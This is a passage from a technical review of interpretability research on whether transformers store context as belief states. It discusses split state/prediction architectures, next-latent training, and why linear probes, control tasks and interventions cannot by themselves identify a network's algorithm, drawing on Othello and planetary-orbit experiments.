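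*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter division in a model with a billion parameters. The prediction stream starts from the same learned vector at every position. It can read the context that the tokens have stored but adds nothing to it. The division lowered the loss by 0.028 nats. Adding the prediction stream to an ordinary transformer after 42.5% of the training run still gave 94% of that reduction. An ordinary transformer must therefore already store context in a form that a separate stream can learn to use.

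The benefit nearly disappears when both models get the same number of arithmetic operations. In that comparison, a model that used the prediction stream throughout training was 0.006 nats worse than an ordinary transformer, and models that added it late in training were 0.005 to 0.009 nats better.

### What the two towers keep

It is hard to tell what the state and prediction parts each compute when they share weights, so Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, gave them separate weights. Kim's first design, Two-tower, has two stacks of layers, a state tower and a prediction tower. The state tower works like an ordinary transformer without an output head. The prediction tower starts again from the current token, and each of its layers attends to the matching layer of the state tower, at the current position and all earlier ones. The prediction tower never attends to its own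 earlier positions and sends nothing back to the state tower.

In Kim's second design, Sequential, every prediction layer attends to the last layer of the state tower. The state tower therefore has to finish before the prediction tower can attend to it, which matches the order in the two-stage hypothesis.

Kim trained these models on 20 billion tokens of web text and used linear probes to read the previous token and the next token from each layer. The table gives the probes' losses in nats at the last layer, where a lower loss means the token is easier to read. Sequential has 12 layers in each tower, and the ordinary transformer has 12 in total.

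| Activation | Previous token | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, state tower | 2.03 | about 5 |
| Sequential, prediction tower | 4.45 | 3.51 |
| Ordinary transformer | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| Guess from the current token alone | 5.24 | 5.24 |

The state tower kept information about the previous token up to its last layer, but predicted the next token hardly better than a guess from the current token alone. The prediction tower gradually lost information about the previous token, with the probe's loss on that token rising from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while the next token became easier to decode.

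The ordinary transformer made this change abruptly in its last two layers. The loss for the previous token was still 2.16 at layer 10, then rose to 3.98 at layer 12. This fits Shai and colleagues' explanation for RRXOR, that the last layer can discard whatever the next prediction doesn't need. But the two jobs also overlapped. By layer 7, well before the loss for the previous token rose, the probe for the next token already did better than the guess from the current token.

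Training made a large difference to these results. In untrained networks, the probe's loss for the previous token was about 7.1. Abdullah X's untrained transformers preserved recent symbols much better, but they had only six symbols and 40 positions. Kim's probes had to choose among thousands of tokens, and random attention over hundreds of positions gives the previous token almost no weight.

The division of labor results partly from the design. The training loss applies only to the output of the prediction tower, so the state tower isn't directly trained to predict the next token. In Sequential, the prediction tower also receives information about earlier tokens only from the last state layer, so that layer must contain any of this information that is useful for prediction.

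### How the prediction tower uses the stored token

Information about the previous token helps a model copy from earlier text. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and each word is one token. At "Lovelace", an attention head in the state tower stores that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in the prediction tower can use that record to attend to "Lovelace", which makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

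Kim's attention measurements fit this account. In each model, the state head that attended most to the previous token gave it 71% to 89% of its attention, compared with 17% to 39% for the corresponding prediction head. Prediction heads attended more strongly to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

Kim then deleted the three state heads that attended most to the previous token. The loss on tokens that a model could copy in this way rose by 0.095 to 0.202 nats, while deleting heads that attended little to the previous token raised it by at most 0.020. The loss over all tokens rose by 0.032 to 0.108 nats, so the deletions mainly harmed copying. But only the larger Sequential model passed every test in stricter comparisons with randomly chosen heads and with heads that had similar attention patterns.

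Another intervention altered an earlier passage so that the model would copy the wrong token, then restored the output of a single state head. In the Sequential models, this undid between 23% and 50% of the change in preference for the right token. This is good causal evidence that the prediction tower uses what the state tower stores. But the stored information here is a record of the previous token, which is more like an index entry than an estimate of a latent state.

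### Reading the finished state

The next table compares the final losses of Kim's models in nats per token. The models in each row have the same number of parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary, and use the same amount of computation per token.

| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Two-tower | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 million | 3.306 | 3.301 | 3.232 |
| 27.3 million | 3.113 | 3.095 | 3.034 |
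| 92 million | 2.865 | 2.838 | 2.801 |
| 327 million | 2.653 | 2.639 | 2.611 |

Sequential's loss is 0.042 to 0.079 nats lower than the ordinary transformer's. Splitting the network into two towers accounts for 0.005 to 0.027 nats of this, and letting every prediction layer read the finished state accounts for the other 0.028 to 0.069.

A control at 92 million parameters also suggests that access to the finished state matters more than separating state from prediction. Kim let the upper six layers continue the residual stream of the lower six, so one stream again handled both state and prediction, but the upper layers still attended to the last lower layer. The loss was 2.826, 0.039 lower than the ordinary transformer's and 0.025 higher than Sequential's.

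When Kim let each prediction layer learn its own mixture of state layers instead of reading only the finished state, the loss fell by another 0.005 to 0.014 nats. The last state layer was always the largest source, but in a model with 12 state layers, the later prediction layers took about a third of their input from the first nine.

Copying explains little of Sequential's gain over Two-tower, although it helped motivate the design. Tokens that a model could copy from earlier text made up 19% of the total but accounted for only 8% to 14% of the gain.

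At 327 million parameters, Kim's version of the model by Monea and colleagues reached a loss of 2.583, lower than Sequential's, but it used nearly twice as much computation. When Kim trained Sequential for longer to match that computation, its loss fell to 2.557. Sequential's lead over the ordinary transformer was smallest at this size. Kim attributes this partly to dividing the layers between two towers, which leaves each tower with half the depth.

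### Why stored context is not a belief state

If the state tower worked like a filter, the prediction tower would need only the newest state activation. Kim ran a similar test by limiting trained prediction towers to the nearest state positions, while the state towers still read the whole text.

When the prediction tower could read state activations from only the nearest 1,024 positions, the loss rose by less than 0.01 nats. It rose by 0.32 to 0.40 nats with the nearest 64 positions and by about 1 to 1.2 nats with the nearest 16. The nearest state activations therefore did not summarize the more distant text well enough, even though the state tower had access to it, so the prediction tower had to read that text's own activations.

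Kim imposed these limits only after training, so the results show what the trained models relied on, not what they could have learned under the limits. During training, the prediction tower could always use older activations, so the state tower was under little pressure to compress the past into its newest one. Kim's results are good evidence that the models separate storing context from predicting, but they do not show filtering.

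### Training each activation to predict the next

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, instead keep the ordinary architecture and train its activations to summarize the past. They argue that a transformer can look up past tokens at any step, so next-token training does not push it to collect everything relevant in one activation.

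*The Belief State Transformer* addresses this problem with a second transformer that reads the end of the text backward. Together, the two predict the token after a given beginning and the token before a given ending. If their predictions are perfect, the forward transformer's activation must be a belief state. In a comparison by Teoh and colleagues, their own method trained more than three times as fast as this one.

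Their method, Next-Latent Prediction, adds a small network called the dynamics model. It receives the transformer's final activation and the next token, and has to predict the transformer's next final activation (the "latent" in the name). The two networks train together. Teoh and colleagues prove that the activation contains everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence if two conditions hold:

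1. The output head computes the correct next-token probabilities from the activation.
2. The dynamics model computes the correct next activation from the current one and the next token.

The proof repeats these two steps. The head gives the probability of each possible next token, and the dynamics model gives the activation that would follow it. The head then gives the probabilities for the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. The first activation therefore determines the probability of every possible continuation.

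The process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a coin flip shows why the second condition matters. The next-symbol forecast is the same after 0 then 1 as after 1 then 0, so next-token training would allow a transformer to use the same activation for both. If the same symbol then followed in both cases, the dynamics model would receive identical inputs and could not produce the two different activations that later forecasts require. The linear networks of Sattar and colleagues must make a similar distinction when they have to predict further ahead.

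The theorem guarantees that the activation is complete, but not that it is compact. An activation that listed every past token would also meet both conditions, because the dynamics model would only need to add the new token to the list. A list of the last few tokens would be enough for any process that can be predicted perfectly from them. Compression has to come from other constraints, such as the limited size of the activation and the dynamics model.

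### Results of Next-Latent Prediction

Teoh and colleagues tested Next-Latent Prediction on simulated taxi routes through Manhattan, where the latent state is the taxi's current intersection. A model should continue two routes in the same way if they reach the same intersection and have the same destination. An ordinary transformer gave identical continuations in 65% of such cases, and one trained with Next-Latent Prediction did so in 71%. Both always chose a legal next turn in the standard test, so next-turn accuracy does not distinguish them.

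When the researchers forced random detours on the models, 85% of routes were valid with ordinary training and 95% with Next-Latent Prediction. A transformer trained to predict several tokens at once also reached 95%, but it gave identical continuations in only 64% of cases.

Next-Latent Prediction did not improve next-token prediction in larger language models. When Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the method raised the loss by about 0.03 nats. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 58.8% with or without the method, and 59.2% when the dynamics model learned to predict two steps ahead.

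The activations contained usable information about later tokens. Starting from a single activation, the dynamics model and the output head can draft several tokens, which the transformer checks. On Wikipedia text, the transformer accepted an average of 3.5 drafted tokens beyond the next one, even though the dynamics model had learned to predict only one step ahead.

Teoh and colleagues did not study the structure of the activations, so it is unknown whether the activations match the beliefs of an exact filter. RRXOR would be a good test, because Shai and colleagues could not decode the whole belief from the last layer of an ordinary transformer. In a transformer trained with Next-Latent Prediction, the last layer should contain the whole belief, though perhaps not in a form that a linear probe can read.

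The method also does not make the transformer recursive, because the transformer still computes each activation by attending to past tokens, even if the dynamics model could have predicted that activation from the previous one. The dynamics model, however, can run on its own as a recurrent network. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer and its dynamics model on sequences of 12 even rearrangements of five objects, then tested both on sequences of 36. The transformer failed on the longer sequences, but the dynamics model stayed above 95% accuracy when given only the transformer's first activation and then the later rearrangements one at a time.

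## Why a linear probe does not identify the algorithm

A linear probe's score depends only on how closely a linear function of the activations matches the target on the test sequences. Two procedures that lead to nearly the same probe outputs on those sequences therefore get nearly the same score, even if they work differently. For example, the dynamics model in Next-Latent Prediction learns to reproduce a transformer's activations, so a probe should read much the same state from both, even though the dynamics model works recursively and the transformer uses attention.

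### A four-symbol window that passes for a filter

In the two-state process from the first section, the state stays the same with probability 0.9, and each symbol matches the state with probability 0.8. A finite-window predictor for this process applies Bayes' rule to only the last four symbols, starting from 0.5 each time. After four As, it gives a probability of 0.962 for state a. The filter gives 0.964 if a long run of As came before those four symbols, and 0.947 if a long run of Bs did.

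Write b for the filter's belief and w for the window's. For any four symbols, w is the average of b over everything that could have come before them. The best possible guess of b from the last four symbols is therefore w itself, and the share of b's variance that it explains is:

R² = Var(w) / Var(b) = 0.1296 / 0.1317 = 0.984

The filter's belief and the belief computed from only the last four symbols have a correlation of 0.992. A probe for the filter's belief would therefore score 0.984 on a network that had never used a fifth symbol. Training would do little to change such a network, because ignoring the older symbols raises its loss by only about 0.001 nats per forecast. This increase is far below the upper bound of (log 2) / 4 = 0.17 nats that the theorem of Sharan and colleagues gives for a four-symbol window.

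The two procedures differ more when the last four symbols are mixed, because the older symbols then matter more. They also differ more if the state changes more slowly. The last row of the table uses a process whose state stays the same with probability 0.99:

| Process | Last four symbols | Window | Filter, after many As | Filter, after many Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A, A, A, A | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
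| Original | A, B, B, A | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.415 |
| Original | A, B, A, B | 0.371 | 0.480 | 0.210 |
| Slower | A, A, A, A | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.809 |

In the slower process, the window explains only about 83% of the variance in the filter's belief. In the original process, a researcher has to choose the test sequences deliberately, since strictly alternating windows make up only 6% of the total. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to game-playing models, looking for adversarial sequences that expose errors. It warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a model has learned the rules of its world.

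Another option is to change the probe's target to b − w, the part of the filter's belief that the last four symbols do not explain, and give the probe w as an extra input. No function of those four symbols can predict any of b − w, so the probe would score 0 on the window predictor. On a network that encodes the filter's belief linearly, it would score 1, because it could read b from the activation and subtract w.

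*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a general version of this correction. The floor is the R² that simple inputs can already achieve, and the ceiling is the R² that the full input allows. The correction measures how much of the distance between them the probe covers. Here the floor is 0.984 and the ceiling is 1, so a probe score of 0.984 looks excellent but covers none of that distance.

The ceiling, the highest R² the data allow, can matter just as much. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, which requires estimating how much the true effects vary between studies. When Garg tested the largest transformer on noisier studies, the probe's R² for this variation fell from 0.64 to 0.34. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, so the probe's R² stayed at about 85% of the ceiling.

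A probe score above a floor does not identify the algorithm either, because each floor rules out only the simpler methods that the researcher included. In the two-state process, for example, a five-symbol window has an R² of 0.994, which is more than 60% of the way from the four-symbol floor to the ceiling.

### From decodable to learned

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the task from its own training data. The results from the untrained transformers showed that the activations of a network with random weights can contain enough information for a probe to do this.

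Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early pretrained language model, for the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. These labels played no part in ELMo's training, so a probe could only predict them by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

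A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% accurate on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call this 26-point difference the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. It was barely better than the linear probe on the real labels but much better at memorizing the random ones.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because that layer made the words themselves easier to recognize.

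Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They repeat this for each later block, retraining on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so the total is small if the probe learns the task from few examples.

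On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit, and the real ones took only 173. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights above them. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, first-layer accuracy was only slightly higher with trained weights (97.8%) than with random ones (95.7%), but the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

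Researchers still use control tasks, although *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputed the assumption behind them, that only the probe can learn random labels. The paper's probe, which prompts the language model, did so well on random labels that it appeared to be the least selective method compared, though the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite.

These methods help separate what the probe computes from what the network computes, but they would not reveal that the predictor uses only a four-symbol window. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target. A probe on the window predictor would have high selectivity if the control gave each sequence a random belief. It would also have a short description length, because the predictor's activation already contains a close match to the filter's belief.

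A control has to preserve the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a written chain of reasoning will help a model answer correctly. Activations from early positions in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position.

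The equivalent for an HMM would shuffle the filter's beliefs among sequences that end in the same four symbols. A probe on the window predictor would do as well with the shuffled beliefs as with the real ones. A probe on a network that encodes the filter's belief would reach 1 with the real beliefs and at most 0.984 with the shuffled ones.

### From decodable to used

Deleting a direction and swapping its value test different things. If a network computes its forecast from an encoded belief, and a researcher deletes that belief by setting it to its average, 0.5, the forecast for another A becomes 0.5 after every sequence. However, as with the volatility forecasters, other damage could make forecasts worse too, and a deletion that has no effect may have missed a second copy of the belief.

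A swap tests whether the forecast changes by a specific amount. For example, if the researcher replaces a belief of 0.2 with one of 0.8 from another run, the predicted probability of an A should rise from 0.356 to 0.644.

Even a swap can mislead if it produces an activation that never occurs in an ordinary run. Suppose an activation contains three numbers:

- p is the belief, which the output head ignores.
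- q is always 0 in ordinary runs.
- r is the forecast, which the network has computed by another route.

The output head returns r + q, while p holds the belief. A probe that reads p + q decodes the belief perfectly, and ordinary regression does not favor p alone, because q never varies without intervention. A swap along the probe's direction that changes its reading from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.3 to both p and q. The change in q raises the forecast by 0.3, close to the correct increase of 0.288, although the head never uses the belief.

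The value of q reveals the problem, because 0.3 lies far outside its usual range. Changing p alone would also reveal it, since the forecast would stay the same. The size of a push also matters. In the two-state process, the filter's belief stays between 0.036 and 0.964, so pushing the reading to 0.99 tests the network on a value it has never encountered. Replacing the whole activation with one from another run avoids impossible combinations within that activation, but it also changes everything else the activation encodes.

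An edit can also fail even when the network uses the state, because later layers may rebuild the old estimate from other positions. This is one possible reason the early patches failed in pretrained language models.

Some of the best-known evidence that a network uses a decoded state comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that they then edited the board that a probe had decoded from the network's activations, and changed those activations to match. The network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

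*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the resulting account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. This is the two-stage hypothesis applied to a game without noise.

Changing the training is another way to study the role of a state. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello transformer with a "myopic" one, trained so that errors in later predictions do not affect the computation at earlier positions. The board was much less decodable in the myopic network. This suggests that ordinary networks encode parts of the board because they are useful for later predictions. But the myopic network also predicted moves less accurately, which may account for some of the difference.

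### From used to computed recursively

A network can use a belief without computing it recursively. The four-symbol window predictor never updates a previous belief, but its output head computes the forecast from the encoded belief, so changing the belief changes the forecast by the right amount.

Well-chosen sequences can rule out a short window, but they cannot show that a network updates its belief recursively. The network could instead use a tree of operations to combine the evidence from all the symbols, and still reach exactly the filter's belief after every sequence. The language models trained on permutations learned two algorithms of this general kind, and neither carried the state forward from one action to the next.

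Editing an earlier belief, the test proposed in the first section, distinguishes all three possibilities. Suppose a network reads a long run of Bs, then A, B, A, B. After the run of Bs, a researcher changes the encoded belief in state a from 0.036 to 0.964. A network that updates this belief should end at 0.480 instead of 0.210. One that combines the original symbols in a tree should stay at 0.210, and the window predictor should stay at 0.371.

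### From not linearly decodable to absent

A linear probe can fail even on a linear representation if many features overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. A network represents concepts linearly if its activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each concept. The concepts are linearly accessible if a linear map can recover them from that sum. When there are more concepts than dimensions, linearly represented concepts may not be linearly accessible.

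Take three concepts in a two-dimensional activation, with at most two present at once. Concept 1 adds the vector (1, 0), concept 2 adds (0.6, 0.6) and concept 3 adds (0, 1). The activation is then:

| Concepts present | Activation | Sum of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 |
| 1 and 2 | (1.6, 0.6) | 2.2 |
| 2 and 3 | (0.6, 1.6) | 2.2 |
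| 1 and 3 | (1, 1) | 2 |

All seven activations differ, so each activation determines which concepts are present. But no linear classifier can always detect concept 2, because it is present at (0.6, 0.6) and absent at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and (0.6, 0.6) lies on the line between those two points.

A researcher may not notice this problem if concepts 1 and 3 never occur together in the probe's data, because the rule "the sum is above 1.1" then detects concept 2 perfectly. When they occur together, the sum is 2, and the probe wrongly reports concept 2. A nonlinear method can avoid this error by searching for the combination of at most two vectors that adds up to the activation.

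The difference between the number of dimensions needed for linear and nonlinear recovery grows with the number of concepts. For a million concepts with 100 present at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096.

They also tested recovery on artificial data with new combinations of concepts. With up to 500 concepts, a search that learned the concept vectors from data reached an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With more concepts, this search fell behind the probe because it could no longer learn the vectors well. A search given the correct vectors still reached about 0.97.

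Sparse autoencoders, which replace the search with a single pass through a trained network, did no better than linear probes. The conference abstract attributes this to the single pass and reports that a search using the autoencoder's own vectors improved the results. An updated version reports that such a search did not close the gap and identifies the learned vectors as the main problem.

On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the search was only slightly more accurate than linear probes (95.8% versus 95.6%). Those tests did not withhold combinations of concepts, so they could not reveal the failure the theory predicts.

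This kind of crowding is more plausible in a language model than in the small transformers trained on HMMs. The transformer trained on Mess3, for example, has a 64-dimensional residual stream, and the belief varies in only two dimensions.

A linear probe can also fail because of how the researcher describes the state, as research on Othello shows. Garg compared published probes with a baseline that used only which player had placed each disc and ignored all flips. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, below the baseline of 0.80. When the categories were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 0.99, compared with a baseline of 0.81.

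Given whose turn it is, labeling a disc black or white carries the same information as labeling it by whether it belongs to the player to move or the opponent. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is white. Converting one label into the other therefore requires an exclusive-or, which a linear map cannot compute.

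A more powerful probe brings back the first problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the original Othello probes were nonlinear, so they may have computed the board themselves. Linear probes later succeeded when squares were labelled "mine" and "theirs", which makes this less of a concern.

### Testing which states a model treats alike

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that many different states may be decodable from the same activations, and that a probe cannot show which of them the model uses. They avoid choosing a description of the state by examining how a model learns new tasks.

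An experiment on Othello gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned a pretrained model on 100 examples. It repeated this with 100 sets of labels and compared the model's answers on other move sequences. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and its answers for different boards should agree no more often than chance.

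The table gives both scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The last two columns divide the pretrained models' scores for different boards according to whether the boards allow the same next moves:

| Network | Same board, untrained | Same board, pretrained | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, pretrained | Same next moves | Different next moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
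| Plain recurrent | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every pretrained network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. Yet pretraining did not make the transformer more consistent across sequences that led to the same board, and it made all five networks worse at distinguishing different boards. They were especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

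Next-symbol training permits the same loss of information in Random-Random-XOR, where different beliefs can lead to the same forecast. The two-step account of Othello-GPT also needs qualifying, because the network may represent the board in detail and still rely mostly on which moves are legal when it learns something new.

But the random labels make this a hard test. A network that encodes the board square by square will tend to give similar answers for similar boards, even though their labels are unrelated. Boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs, which could explain part of the difference between the last two columns. Pretraining clearly helped on less arbitrary tasks. The transformer judged which color had more discs with 95.6% accuracy with pretraining and 75.4% without.

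Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. Its forecasts had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, using correct forces for 1% of the positions. Its force predictions for the other positions were poor.

In a larger experiment, researchers searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the squared distance. The search instead returned a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

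A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the model could not have inferred the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by rescaling the forces in the first experiment and providing two correct forces for each test system in the second. Missing information about mass therefore does not fully explain the failure.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the data format was partly responsible. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens with random initial embeddings, so it had to learn which tokens represented neighboring positions. In the released model, a linear probe of the token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a network needs accurate positions to calculate distances or forces.

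Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs so that forecasting errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. When the network could use two positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the parameters of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse parameters. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two-position network calculates forces, as Newton did, while the 100-position network fits an ellipse to the past positions, as Kepler did. The 100-position network made better forecasts.

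Both descriptions could therefore be decoded from both networks with an R² of about 0.9 or more, so a researcher who had probed for only one description could have concluded that either network used the corresponding method. Even the R² of 0.999 is not conclusive, because the sun's mass was the same in every simulation and the force therefore depended only on the planet's current position, which was part of the input. Probing an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from training.

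A more accurate readout of a physical quantity does not guarantee better forecasts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to forecast planetary motion, with additional outputs for quantities such as force and angular momentum. Learning to output angular momentum improved the forecasts, even though the network did not use that output to make them. But across their experiments, which also included models of pendulums and springs, more accurate readouts or estimates of acceleration did not always make long forecasts more reliable.
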